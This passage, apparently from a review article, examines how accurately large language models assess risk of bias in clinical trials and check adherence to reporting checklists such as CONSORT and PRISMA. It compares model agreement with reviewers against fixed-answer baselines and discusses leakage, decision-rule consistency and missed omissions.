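| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

All four confidence intervals for agreement with reviewers on RoB 2 include zero.

Gandhi and colleagues combined the template with the official RoB 2 guidance and tested only o3, on 50 trials drawn at random from 50 different meta-analyses. Their design is more informative because each trial has two independent human ratings, one published by the original reviewers and a new one from a panel that had not seen the first. For the overall rating, the linearly weighted kappa was 0.36 between the panel and the original reviewers, 0.23 between o3 and the panel, and 0.14 between o3 and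 the original reviewers. In three of the five domains, however, o3 agreed with the panel better than the original reviewers did. It agreed less well than they did on randomisation, where the kappa between the panel and the original reviewers was 0.63, and on deviations from the intended treatment, where o3's kappa with the panel was 0.03.

Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) also drew on the template for the prompt they describe in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*. They added RoB 2's decision trees as written rules and refined the prompt on three trials until the results fully matched the published ratings. On 29 new trials from Cochrane reviews, o3-mini-high gave the right rating for only 73% of domains in one run and 76% in another, even though "some concerns" and "high risk" had been merged, which makes the task easier.

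These results suggest that a good prompt is not the main factor. Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, credit the 89.5% to structured prompting, but Nyrhi and colleagues used a prompt derived from the same one and got a kappa of around 0.1 on RoB 2. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tried three prompts with Claude 2 on the same 100 trials, two very similar and one much shorter, and kappa for the overall rating only ranged from 0.19 to 0.28. Better models don't explain the pattern either, since the 2023 models had the higher scores.

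The tool probably accounts for much of the drop, because RoB 2 requires more inference and its overall rating can be no better than its worst domain rating. But the trials and reviewers also changed. Gong and colleagues report that one research group obtained a kappa of 0.24 with GPT-4o on 100 trials from major journals, then 0.43 on 61 trials in newborns. None of these studies had the same reviewers rate the same trials with both tools, which would be needed to separate the effect of the tool from that of the trials.

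Another difference is that Lai, Ge and colleagues had experts rate the trials afresh under the same criteria that went into the prompt. Huang and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two sets of ratings for the same 40 trials. Its average accuracy across domains was 74% against their own reviewers, who used one agreed set of criteria and, like the model, read only the main article. Against the published Cochrane ratings, it was 65%. Some Cochrane reviewers had given trials the benefit of the doubt, one reasoning that an experienced team had probably left out details for lack of space. Models and people both seem to agree better with a rater who uses the same written interpretation of the tool.

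### What a fixed answer would score

Two studies tested older models on randomised trials. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues gave Claude 2 each article, along with the trial's protocol or registry entry where one existed. Claude 2 matched Cochrane's overall RoB 2 rating for 41 of 100 trials, with a weighted kappa of 0.22. Rose and colleagues took one trial from each of 100 Cochrane reviews, using 25 to develop a prompt and 75 to test it. ChatGPT-4o received only the methods section of each article. It matched the reviewers' overall RoB 1 rating for 50.7% of the test trials, with a kappa of 0.22, and two runs of the model gave the same rating for 74.7%.

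Rose and colleagues reasonably conclude that ChatGPT is unlikely to be guessing, since its 50.7% agreement with the reviewers is well above the 37.1% expected by chance. But the reviewers had rated 53 of the 75 trials as high risk, so rating every trial "high" without reading it would have produced 71% agreement. The published counts allow the same check on several of the studies.

| Study and what the model rated | Model's agreement | Best fixed answer | Kappa |
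|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues: overall, RoB 1 | 51% | 71% ("high") | 0.22 |
| Gandhi and colleagues: overall, against the panel | 46% | 48% ("some concerns") | 0.23 |
| Gandhi and colleagues: overall, against published ratings | 36% | 56% ("low") | 0.14 |
| Huang and colleagues: overall, 20 trials, against own reviewers | 65% | 75% ("some concerns") | not given |
| Lai, Lin and Liu: domains, low or not low | 73% and 76% | 79% ("low") | 0.32 and 0.34 |

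The kappas for Lai, Lin and Liu come from pooling their published counts over the five domains. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because choosing the best fixed answer requires knowing the reference ratings. A fixed answer has a kappa of zero and the models score above that, so they do pick up something from the articles, but not enough to make their ratings more accurate, trial by trial, than giving every trial the same rating. Rose and colleagues mention that Šuster and colleagues reached much the same conclusion on a far larger, automatically assembled collection.

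Reported results are better for cohort studies, which follow groups of people without assigning them to a treatment. In *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models*, Xia, Lai and colleagues (2025) had three models assess 30 such studies. On an eight-item scale, reduced to low or high risk, the models were right 81% to 83% of the time. But the experts compared the models' ratings with Cochrane's before settling the reference ratings, and re-examined the articles where the two differed. Experts who have seen a model's answer may drift towards it, so these figures are likely to be too high. Despite the high average, ChatGPT-4o caught only 55% of the high-risk cases when judging whether a study had selected its population properly.

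### Harsh ratings and missing protocols

In Gandhi's sample of 50 trials, the original reviewers rated 6 as high risk, the panel rated 11 and o3 rated 17. The panel agreed with o3 on only 5 of those 17. The worst-domain rule magnifies small differences. Of the 15 trials that the panel rated as low risk overall, o3 rated 6 as "some concerns", in three cases because of a single domain.

Both human sources rated a 2020 trial by Kim low risk in all five domains, but o3 rated it "high risk" in four and "some concerns" in the fifth. That looks more like a failure to read the file than strictness.

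Models often rate trials more harshly than reviewers do, but not always. For the RoB 2 trials in Nyrhi's study, the published rates imply that reviewers rated 20 of 100 as high risk, while o3 gave that rating to about 29, DeepSeek to 26, Grok to 13 and Gemini to 2. Grok was harsh in a different way, giving "some concerns" to trials that reviewers had rated "low". Claude 2 and ChatGPT-4o were more lenient than reviewers. ChatGPT-4o gave a milder rating to 25 of the 53 trials that reviewers had rated high risk, perhaps because the methods section doesn't show how many patients dropped out.

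Gandhi and colleagues blame their prompt for o3's severity. It told the model to base every judgement strictly on reported information, without speculation. When an article says nothing about a safeguard, a literal reading leads to "no information" and often to a worse rating, where a reviewer might make an inference. Lai, Lin and Liu found cases of exactly this. Reviewers accepted the phrase "centralized randomization" as a sign that the sequence was concealed, while the model's explanation pointed to the absence of the term "allocation concealment" and the rating was "some concerns". Of the 74 mismatches they examined, 55 came from a different judgement on the same facts and 19 from facts that the model had missed or got wrong. (Whether models obey the tool's own decision rules is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

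For the domain on selective reporting, a reviewer also needs the protocol, the plan researchers wrote before the trial began, to check whether they reported only their favourable results. Nyrhi and colleagues gave the models the protocols they had as files. Where there was no file, the prompt asked the models to retrieve the protocol, and all four failed even when they had correctly identified the trial's registration number. The researchers ran the models in a basic chat mode with no additional features enabled, so these failures may reflect the set-up more than what the models could do with a search tool.

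They then tested how much the missing protocols mattered. For trials without a protocol, they replaced the model's rating for that domain with the reviewers' own and recalculated the overall rating. Agreement within the domain necessarily rose, to a kappa of about 0.95. Overall agreement barely changed, going from 0.06 to 0.05 for o3 and from 0.12 to 0.19 for DeepSeek. The models were also too strict in the other domains. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues similarly found no striking difference between trials with a protocol or registry entry and the 16 trials without either.

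Guideline panels lower their confidence in a body of evidence when its trials are at high risk of bias, and Gandhi and colleagues warn that needlessly harsh ratings could weaken clinical recommendations. Nyrhi and colleagues suggest using models for triage, with people checking every trial the model flags, but this saves very little work if the model flags nearly all of them.

### Could the published ratings leak in?

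Cochrane reviews are online, so a model may reproduce a trial's published rating from its training data, or look it up if it has web access. Either would inflate its agreement with the reviewers.

Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tried to guard against this by leaving the name RoB 2 out of their main prompt and describing the procedure instead, so that the name would not lead the model to recall a rating. Their shortest prompt, which they considered more exposed to contamination, raised agreement on the overall rating from 41% to 47% but lowered kappa from 0.22 to 0.19, so any effect of recall was small.

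Gandhi and colleagues, who had left web browsing on, argue that o3's kappa of 0.14 with the published ratings shows that it was not repeating memorised ones. This rules out wholesale copying, but o3 could still have copied a few ratings, in which case its real agreement is even lower. Their own data support a better argument. The panel's ratings did not exist before the study, and o3 agreed with them more (0.23) than with the published ones, whereas copying would have done the reverse. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude.

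There is also weak evidence of leakage. Rose and colleagues found much better agreement on randomisation (78.7%) than on the overall rating. A model could have memorised the randomisation ratings, which Cochrane reviews print, but RoB 1 has no official overall rating to memorise. However, randomisation is also one of the easier things to find in an article, which could explain the better agreement. Copied mistakes would be stronger evidence. Lai, Lin and Liu found a typing error in Cochrane's ratings of one trial, which affected three domains. The model matched the mistaken rating in one domain in one of its two runs, so correcting the error lowered its accuracy in that domain. A single match could easily be a coincidence, but a larger collection of known errors would be a good test for copying.

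Li and colleagues avoided the problem almost entirely. They took 24 trials published in 2025, checked that none was in the data they had used to train their model, and had two reviewers rate the trials from scratch.

### Can a model be wrong when the reviewers disagree?

If reviewers are unreliable, a low kappa might reflect their errors. Nyrhi and colleagues lean towards this reading when they point out that models and trained reviewers score about the same on RoB 2. Reviewers do misapply the tool, and the original review authors in Gandhi's sample may also have had a reason to be lenient, since trials with a low risk of bias make a review's conclusions look stronger. The independent panel was harsher, rating three trials as high risk that the original authors had rated low, and none as low that they had rated high. A strict model could be more accurate than the reviewers in some of these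 cases. If the prompt doesn't specify the outcome, the model may also be rating the risk of bias for pain while the reviewers rated it for survival, and both ratings can be right.

However, unreliable reviewers do not explain every low score a model gets. Suppose that half the trials are truly at high risk, that two reviewers each rate 80% of trials correctly as high or low, and that their errors are independent. They will agree on 68% of trials, a kappa of 0.36. A perfect model would agree with either of them on 80%, a kappa of 0.60. So errors in the reference judgements limit how well a model can score, but a model at least as accurate as the reviewers should agree with them at least as well as they agree with each other.

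Gandhi's study allows this comparison on a single set of trials. The panel and the original reviewers gave the same overall rating to 54% of trials. o3 matched the panel on 46% and the original reviewers on 36%. With 50 trials, the confidence intervals for the kappas overlap, so chance could explain part of the gap, but the gap suggests that o3 made errors beyond the usual disagreement between reviewers. Nyrhi and colleagues had no second human rating of their trials, so they compared their models with a kappa from other raters and other trials, which is a much weaker comparison.

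The argument depends on the reviewers' errors being independent. If reviewers share a habit, such as trusting well-known research teams, they will make the same mistakes, and a model without the habit will look worse than it is. Checking for this requires going back to the articles. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues did so for the 18 domain ratings where Claude 2 and Cochrane were at opposite ends of the scale. They agreed with Cochrane six times, chose "some concerns" twelve times, and never agreed with Claude. They knew which rating was whose, which may have influenced them, and Claude 2 is an old model. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that Claude's ratings were right where the reviewers' were wrong.

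On this evidence, a low kappa with published ratings does little to show that a model is wrong about any particular trial. It also gives no reason to think the model is right, and a human kappa of 0.16 from another study doesn't change that.

### Newer models and human checking

The models discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier, and reviewers already use newer ones. *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition*, a review from May 2026, used versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus for a first round of RoB 2 ratings, while two of its authors rated the studies independently.

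The newest model with a measured error rate in these studies is GPT-5-mini, a small model. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, published in November 2026, reports its ratings of 128 observational studies of industrial chemicals and health, made with a different bias tool. The model was given relevant passages that people had already picked out. It matched the reference rating exactly in 64.5% of cases, compared with 87.5% to 91.4% for human raters. Kappa was 0.20, but Gwet's AC2, the weighted version of AC1, was 0.88. The strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better, but these results don't show by how much.

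Li and colleagues trained a small open model, Gemma 2 9B, on 4,321 published RoB 1 ratings. On 24 new trials it was right 73–74% of the time, compared with 52–60% before training. Rating everything "low risk" would have scored 68%, slightly below the trained model but above the original. The task was also easier than a full RoB 1 assessment, because a clinician chose the passage for each rating and the team left out selective reporting.

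Most of these researchers recommend that people check the output. Rose and colleagues calculate how much work people would save if a model replaced one of the two reviewers who normally rate each trial and an adjudicator settled disagreements. If the model and the remaining reviewer agreed 51% of the time, people would make 1.49 assessments per trial, compared with 2.19 for two reviewers who agree 81% of the time. The calculation doesn't account for errors, and the adjudicator would not see trials where the model and the reviewer made the same mistake, because their ratings would agree.

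Li's study is one of the few to measure how well people check a model's ratings. Two clinicians reviewed all 161 of the trained model's ratings, each shown with a quotation from the article and a short explanation. Neither changed a correct rating to a wrong one, and accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%. But one clinician corrected only 13 of 42 wrong ratings and the other 18 of 43. Some of the uncorrected ratings may be defensible even though they differ from the reference, since Li's two expert reviewers also disagreed on 12 ratings at first. A plausible explanation beside a wrong rating may also make the rating easier to accept.

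## Following the decision rules inside an assessment tool

When a model's RoB 2 rating differs from a reviewer's, the model may have misread the article, or it may have answered the signalling questions sensibly and then given a rating that doesn't follow from its answers. Researchers can check for the second error without knowing the correct rating, by running RoB 2's algorithm on the model's answers and comparing the result with the model's rating.

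Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, did this for ten models with a benchmark called LogiMed-RoB. (This is not the Huang whose team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials.) Its 860 trials and 14,820 questions are split between two separate tests. The rule-following test uses only 201 trials, which yield 626 assessments because reviewers rate each outcome separately. Each assessment has 22 signalling questions. The other 659 trials have RoB 1 ratings and supply 1,048 questions about whether a model finds the evidence behind a rating.

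### Turning RoB 2 into code

Ten of the 22 signalling questions apply only after certain answers to earlier ones. Question 2.3, in the domain on deviations from the intended treatment, asks whether being in a trial led anyone to depart from the plan. For example, a patient disappointed to be in the comparison group might seek the new treatment elsewhere. The question applies only if patients or staff knew who was getting which treatment, or if the article doesn't make this clear. Otherwise the answer should be "not applicable".

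Huang, Tang and colleagues wrote these conditions as code, together with the tables that turn answers into domain ratings and the worst-domain rule for the overall rating. They then measured three kinds of consistency, where N is the number of assessments:

atomic consistency = conditional questions handled correctly / (10 × N)

domain consistency = domain ratings that follow from the model's own answers / (5 × N)

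aggregation consistency = overall ratings equal to the worst domain rating / N

A model handles a conditional question correctly if it outputs "not applicable" exactly when the condition is not met, whether or not its answer to an applicable question is true. Complete consistency is the share of assessments with no deviation at any of the three levels.

### One trial in one domain

One published example is a small trial that compared a programme called TEAM, which a nurse helped to deliver, with usual treatment. Each group had 19 patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave these answers for domain 2:

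| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 2.1 Did patients know which treatment they were getting? | Yes |
| 2.2 Did the staff know? | Yes |
| 2.3 Did the trial context cause deviations from the planned treatment? | No |
| 2.4 Were the deviations likely to affect the outcome? | Not applicable |
| 2.5 Were they balanced between the groups? | Not applicable |
| 2.6 Was the analysis appropriate? | Yes |
| 2.7 Could an inappropriate analysis have changed the result substantially? | Not applicable |

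The model handled all four conditional questions (2.3, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.7) correctly but then rated the domain "low risk". Huang, Tang and colleagues say these answers lead to "some concerns", so they present the rating as a failure of domain consistency.

Under the official guidance, however, Gemini's rating did follow from its answers. *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019) divides the domain into two parts. Questions 2.1 to 2.5 give "low" if people knew the treatment groups but the trial context caused no deviations. Questions 2.6 and 2.7 give "low" if the analysis was appropriate. Gemini's answers give "low" for both parts, which makes the whole domain "low".

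The paper's other two examples of broken RoB 2 rules are also doubtful. In one, Gemini answered "no information" to question 3.2, then answered 3.3, which applies only after a "no" or "probably no". But question 3.2 asks whether there is evidence that missing data did not bias the result, and the official tool doesn't include "no information" among its answers. If an article contains no such evidence, the natural answer is "no", and then 3.3 applies. In the other, Gemini rated four domains "some concerns" and the trial "high risk" overall, which the guidance allows when concerns in several domains substantially lower confidence in the result.

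### From 98.88% to 45.13%

| Model | Atomic | Domain | Aggregation | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 87.6% | 99.6% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9% | 83.9% | 94.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 79.2% | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3% | 78.7% | 96.2% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% | 18.9% |
| Baichuan M3 (medical) | 94.0% | 72.6% | 99.3% | 11.6% |
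| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 51.4% | 99.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.0% | 61.5% | 99.8% | 1.3% |
| Baichuan M2 (medical) | 85.9% | 56.9% | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 60.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 98.88% of single conditions correctly, but only 45.13% of its assessments were consistent from end to end. An assessment counts as consistent only if its ten conditions, five domain ratings and overall rating are all consistent, so even a small error rate at each step can make many assessments inconsistent. Huang, Tang and colleagues call this an error compounding effect.

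Gemini made few errors on the ten conditions. If its errors were independent, it would get all ten right in 0.9888¹⁰ = 89% of assessments, and the observed share was 88.99%. Its ratings were consistent in all five domains in only 46.75% of assessments. The rates for the individual domains were 95.13%, 58.48%, 87.91%, 97.47% and 99.10%, and their product is about 47%. If domain 2 were perfectly consistent and the other rates stayed the same, the product would be about 81%.

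Multiplying works less well for some other models because their errors are not independent. Multiplying DeepSeek's five domain figures gives 32%, but the observed share was 37%, so its errors tended to occur in the same assessments. For Llama 3.3, multiplying predicts that all ten conditions would be right in about 2% of assessments, or roughly 14, but this never happened. The model probably got the same condition wrong nearly every time.

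Because domain 2 causes most of Gemini's loss, the doubtful rule in the TEAM example matters a lot. Trials in which people know the treatment groups are common, and if the benchmark's code contains the same rule, it penalises models for correct ratings of such trials. The benchmark's prompt also gives different conditions from the official ones for questions 2.4 and 2.5. However, there is some evidence that the code isn't simply wrong, because for seven of the eight models with published figures, the domain 2 ratings it derived matched expert ratings better than the models' own did. Reviewers may be stricter about these trials than the guidance requires. Running the saved answers through the official tables would show how much of the 45% is due to the models' errors.

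The set-up also affects the headline figure. The prompts printed in the paper explain how to answer each question but don't include the table that turns answers into a domain rating, so the models had to know it from training. The researchers excluded outputs they could not parse even after retries, which left 554 of 626 assessments for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 625 for Gemini 3 Flash. If the missing outputs count as failures, complete consistency is 40% for Pro and 38% for Flash, so Pro's lead almost disappears. Each model ran only once.

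### Does medical training help?

The developer of Baichuan M2 and M3 specialised them for medicine. M3 was more consistent than three of the four general open-weight models, but DeepSeek and all four proprietary models scored higher than M3 on both domain consistency and complete consistency. M2 was among the weakest models. When it had found the experts' evidence, it still gave the wrong rating in 40% of cases, compared with 19% to 28% for the other nine models.

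This is weak evidence about specialised training, because the ten models also differ in size, age and general ability. A fair test would compare one model before and after medical training. Still, the results show that a medical label is a poor reason to choose a model for this job. Medical training may mostly teach diagnosis and treatment, whereas RoB 2 assesses how researchers run trials. Training on the task itself looks more promising, judging by the small Gemma model that Li and colleagues trained on published bias ratings.

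### Consistent and wrong, or right without the evidence

A model can follow every decision rule and still reach the wrong rating. If it misses a sentence saying that staff knew the next assignment, it may answer that the sequence was concealed, and the rules will then lead from that false answer to "low risk".

LogiMed-RoB shows that a more consistent model can be less accurate. Llama 4 Maverick was fully consistent in 1.3% of assessments and GPT 5.1 in 23.8%. But when code derived the domain ratings from each model's answers, Llama's ratings matched the experts' 67% of the time and GPT's 55%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 71%. The paper doesn't report how often giving the same answer every time would have matched the experts.

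The reverse also happens, when a model gives the right rating without the evidence for it. To measure this, Huang, Tang and colleagues gave each model numbered sentences from the RoB 1 trials and asked it to pick the ones that justified its rating. They compared its choice M with the experts' choice E using Jaccard similarity, the number of sentences in both sets divided by the number in either:

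J = |M ∩ E| / |M ∪ E|

blind guess rate = P(rating correct and J < 0.8)

reasoning failure rate = P(rating wrong, given J ≥ 0.8)

The blind guess rate was between 32% and 48% of all answers, and the reasoning failure rate was between 19% and 40%.

"Blind guess" is too strong a name for a correct rating whose supporting sentences overlap with the experts' by less than 0.8. If the experts marked one to three sentences, only an exact match reaches 0.8, so a model that picks the right sentence plus one other is counted as guessing. Gemini 3 Flash's blind-guess rate is 46% at this threshold but only 3% at 0.1, so it rarely gave a correct rating with almost no overlap. The published example isn't convincing either. The question is about missing outcome data in a trial of doxycycline for a blistering skin disease. The experts marked a sentence about recruiting 256 patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the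 same "low" rating but picked two sentences about how the researchers handled missing data, which look more relevant.

Some of the reasoning failures may also come from which sentences the experts chose. One model's accuracy fell from 64% to 61% when it received only those sentences, perhaps because they leave out context that the experts used.

Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with another method in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*. They had GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 use RoB 2 to rate 97 trials from one Cochrane review. When they merged the ratings into two categories, the models matched the reviewers in 90% to 98% of cases, depending on the domain. GPT-5 also matched every overall rating, which is easier if nearly all the trials fall into one category. Without merging, the models matched the reviewers in 42% to 71% of cases.

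They then searched each article for passages related to each of the model's claims, and GPT-5 judged whether the passages supported it. Only 60% to 65% of the claims had support. The true share of unsupported claims could be lower than the reported 35% to 40%, because the search could miss relevant passages and a quotation can't easily show that an article doesn't mention something. GPT-5 was also judging its own output in a third of the test. Even so, high agreement with reviewers doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons are in the article.

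### Letting code apply the rules

Because the rules are explicit, ordinary code can apply them. The model answers the signalling questions, and the code works out which questions apply, looks up each domain rating and takes the worst one as the overall rating. All three kinds of consistency are then 100% by construction, even for Llama 3.3.

In LogiMed-RoB, this change raised agreement with expert domain ratings for six of the eight models tested. Qwen3 gained the most, rising from 35% to 58%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 3 points. GPT 5.1 and DeepSeek stayed about the same. The weaker models were evidently much better at answering the questions than at combining the answers.

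Huang, Lai and colleagues had tried the same remedy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year earlier. In their prompt tests Claude overused "not applicable", so they removed that option and let the algorithm ignore answers it didn't need. The biggest gain was in domain 2 for the 20 trials where reviewers asked about the effect of sticking to the treatment. Claude's own ratings matched the reviewers' for 55% of these trials, and the ratings the algorithm derived from its answers matched for 95%. However, the reviewers had rated 19 of the 20 trials "high risk", so answering "high" every time would also have scored 95%. In the corresponding domain for the other 20 trials, where the ratings varied more, agreement rose only from 65% to 67.5%.

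*ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a working tool that divides the labour this way. The software splits an uploaded trial report into paragraphs. For each signalling question, it retrieves the three paragraphs that look most relevant and gives them to the model with the question and the official advice on answering it. The model gives an answer and an explanation, a reviewer accepts or changes them, and code applies RoB 2's flowcharts to the answers. The reviewer can therefore see which answer led to a bad rating and correct that answer.

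The model's answers remain the weak point. On 245 children's trials that experts had assessed by hand, the best of four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.71 (0.82 on the paper's other average) with the whole article in the prompt. With only three retrieved paragraphs, its F1 was 0.65, and the search ranked the passage experts had marked in its top three less than half the time. Reviewers used the tool itself, then running on GPT-3.5, on another 276 trials and replaced 42.4% of the model's answers. They saw those answers before giving their own, so they may have missed some errors.

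The worst-domain rule can also turn a small error rate in each domain into a larger one overall. Suppose a trial is at low risk in all five domains, and the model's answers lead to the right rating in each domain 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the code will rate the trial low overall in only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of cases. Every error here makes the rating harsher, since "low" is the best possible rating. Without human corrections, ROBoto2 rated 101 of the 276 trials "high risk", while the reviewers gave that rating to 47.

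Chintalapati and colleagues attribute the excess to cautious answers, because the stronger models chose "no information" too often. But GPT-3.5 seems to have produced the 101 ratings, and it almost never gave that answer, so this explanation probably doesn't fit well. Ordinary mistakes could explain the excess, because the worst-domain rule pushes the resulting ratings upwards.

### Reviewers may override the algorithm

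RoB 2's algorithm only proposes a rating. In *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) tell reviewers to check the proposed rating and change it where appropriate. If the answers lead to "high risk" but the problem is too small to matter for the result, the reviewer should override the rating and record why. A model that departs from the algorithm might therefore be doing what a good reviewer does, but LogiMed-RoB would count its rating as an error.

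This objection is right in principle, but it explains few of the deviations. If the models had been making sensible exceptions, their own ratings should have matched the experts' better than the ratings the code derived. For six of the eight models they matched worse, and for the other two there was no real difference overall. In domain 2, however, GPT 5.1's own ratings agreed with the experts' 65% of the time, compared with 46% for the derived ones. Given the doubts about that domain's rules, this could reflect a flaw in the benchmark as easily as good judgement by the model.

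Overriding the algorithm's rating also requires a reason. The domain outputs printed in the paper contain answers, quotations and a rating, but no explanation of why the rating differs from the algorithm's, so readers can't tell a deliberate exception from a mistake. A tool in which code proposes the rating can still allow exceptions by asking the reviewer for a written reason and storing it with the original proposal. A model could also suggest exceptions and give reasons, but none of these studies tested whether its reasons would be sound.

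## Checking research papers against reporting checklists

Reporting checklists are used to check whether an article states particular pieces of information. This is a narrower task than deciding how far to trust a trial's result, which reviewers do with RoB 2. The best-known checklist, CONSORT, covers reports of randomised trials. Its 2010 version has 25 items, or 37 counting sub-items, such as the dates of recruitment and the method of generating the random sequence. SPIRIT covers trial protocols, PRISMA covers systematic reviews, and CHEERS covers economic evaluations, which compare the costs and benefits of treatments. Many journals ask authors to follow these checklists, but someone still has to check whether they did.

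Suppose a trial report states that nurses enrolled patients from an open list on the ward wall, which showed who would get which treatment. The report passes a checklist question about allocation because it describes how the researchers allocated patients, but a risk-of-bias reviewer would rate the trial "high risk" because the nurses could see the next assignment. The checklist judgement looks easier to automate because the report should contain a sentence that answers the question, though a model won't find one if the information is missing.

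### 119 questions about 200 articles

Jiang, Ying and colleagues, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing the Adherence of Randomized Controlled Trial Publications*, turned the SPIRIT and CONSORT checklists into 119 multiple-choice questions and answered them for 200 articles, the protocol and the results paper of each of 100 trials. Two experts independently answered the questions for 25 of the trials and reached a kappa of 0.94, far higher than reviewers usually reach on RoB 2, a tool for assessing risk of bias. People evidently agree much more about what an article reports than about how biased the trial might be.

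Some questions ask only whether the information is there, such as whether the article gives any results for harms that the researchers did not assess systematically. Others ask for details of what the researchers did or found. For a drug trial, one question asks which of the dose, frequency and length of treatment the article mentions, if any.

GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.856 on the 40 test articles, with scores on single questions ranging from 0.495 to 1. Always choosing the most common answer from the training articles scored 0.764. This method does well because many questions have the same answer for almost every article. For example, only 4% of articles reported informed consent materials.

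These averages combine both kinds of question, but errors in a larger comparison suggest that "what exactly was done" is the harder kind. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT Reporting Guidelines* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 150 trials. The models often cited a sentence about the wrong step of randomisation, treating a description of how the researchers generated the random sequence as evidence that they had concealed it from the staff enrolling patients.

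### How 93% accuracy can hide missed omissions

An editor uses a checklist mainly to find what authors left out. Most papers report most items, so a model can be right most of the time and still be poor at finding omissions. In the table, the third column and the 93% for GPT-4o mini are calculated from the published figures.

| Study and model | Accuracy | Always answering "reported" | Missing items caught | Reported items recognised |
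|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Girolamo and colleagues: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 85% | 56% | 99% |
| Di Girolamo and colleagues: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 85% | 98% | 93% |
| Di Girolamo and colleagues: ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 86% | 61% | 66% |
| Kataoka and colleagues: Qwen3-Max | 78% | 63% | 49% | 95% |
| Srinivasan and colleagues: GPT-4o mini | 81% | 75% | 93% | 77% |

The first three rows come from *Pragmatic Assessment of Different AI Large Language Models for Extraction of CONSORT Items*, in which Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and Di Girolamo uploaded 50 trial manuscripts submitted to *The BMJ* and asked each chatbot to complete the CONSORT checklist. Claude and Gemini were equally accurate, but Claude failed to flag 44% of the items missing from the manuscripts, and Gemini about 2%. These miss rates assume that a "positive" is a missing item, because the researchers report sensitivity without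 defining the term. Their confidence intervals show that positives were the rarer class, about 15% of items, and in *BMJ* manuscripts those are presumably the missing ones. The accuracy figures leave out items on which the chatbot gave no decision, 20% of the total for Claude and 12% for Gemini.

Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, ran Qwen3-Max on 120 systematic reviews. On 14 PRISMA items, the model missed all 338 omissions. One of these items covers how the reviewers tabulated or displayed their results. Experts found this missing from 92 reviews, and the model marked it as reported in all 92.

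The choice of model can reverse this tendency. In a smaller sample of ten reviews, GPT-4o recognised 97% of the reported items and caught 34% of the missing ones, while GPT-5 recognised 77% and caught 86%. An editor who wants to find omissions would prefer GPT-5, although it wrongly marks more reported items as missing. Two models added later, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, were 81% and 80% accurate on ten other reviews, no better than Grok-4 Fast at 83%.

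He and colleagues report F1 scores for each class of answer. The best models scored nearly 0.89 on items that the article reported adequately, but no model scored above 0.385 on items that were inadequate or missing. GPT-4o scored 0.17 on those items, below the 0.26 that calling every item missing would have scored. The answer format may have contributed to the low scores, because the prompt told the models to list only the non-compliant and not-applicable items, and anything they left off counted as compliant.

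Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, had models judge one checklist item at a time and give a rationale before each decision. The models erred mainly by missing items that were reported. GPT-4o mini overlooked 23% of these, though it rarely credited an item that was missing. The team then used it on 21,041 trials and found that articles published since 2010 reported 57% of items on average. Because the model overlooks reported items, the true figure may well be higher, although the team tried to reduce errors by keeping only the decisions the model had labelled high-confidence.

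### Strict answers and lenient reviewers in CHEERS

A test of ChatGPT-4o on 110 economic evaluations also found the model too strict. The model answered yes or no for each of the 26 CHEERS items, with an explanation and a quotation, and two human reviewers rated each answer for accuracy and support. Agreement was 72.3% when the researchers used the harsher rating wherever the reviewers differed, and 94.7% when they used the more lenient one.

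The lower figure counts an accurate answer with weak support as a disagreement, while the higher one doesn't. Counted the same way as the higher figure, the lower one is 77.6%. By the harsher ratings, the model caught 86% of the missing items but recognised only 75% of the reported ones. Always answering "yes" would have been right 78% of the time, slightly more often than the model.

The model did well at checking whether authors reported how they characterised uncertainty, which economic evaluations usually discuss under a recognisable label. It did badly on differences in effects between groups of people and on the influence of patients and others on the study. By the harsher ratings, it recognised only 10% to 12% of the papers that covered these subjects, perhaps because authors address them in passing and in varied words.

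The reviewers are a weak reference standard. They rated the model's answers instead of completing the checklist themselves, so a plausible explanation from the model could have swayed them. They also disagreed a lot, and each reviewer's average kappa with the others was between 0.07 and 0.24. This was partly because they applied CHEERS more strictly than its designers intended. Authors normally use it just to give the page where each item appears.

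### When the article is silent

Under CONSORT item 3b, a trial report should describe any important changes to the methods after the trial began. If an article mentions no changes, there may have been none, or the article may have left them out.

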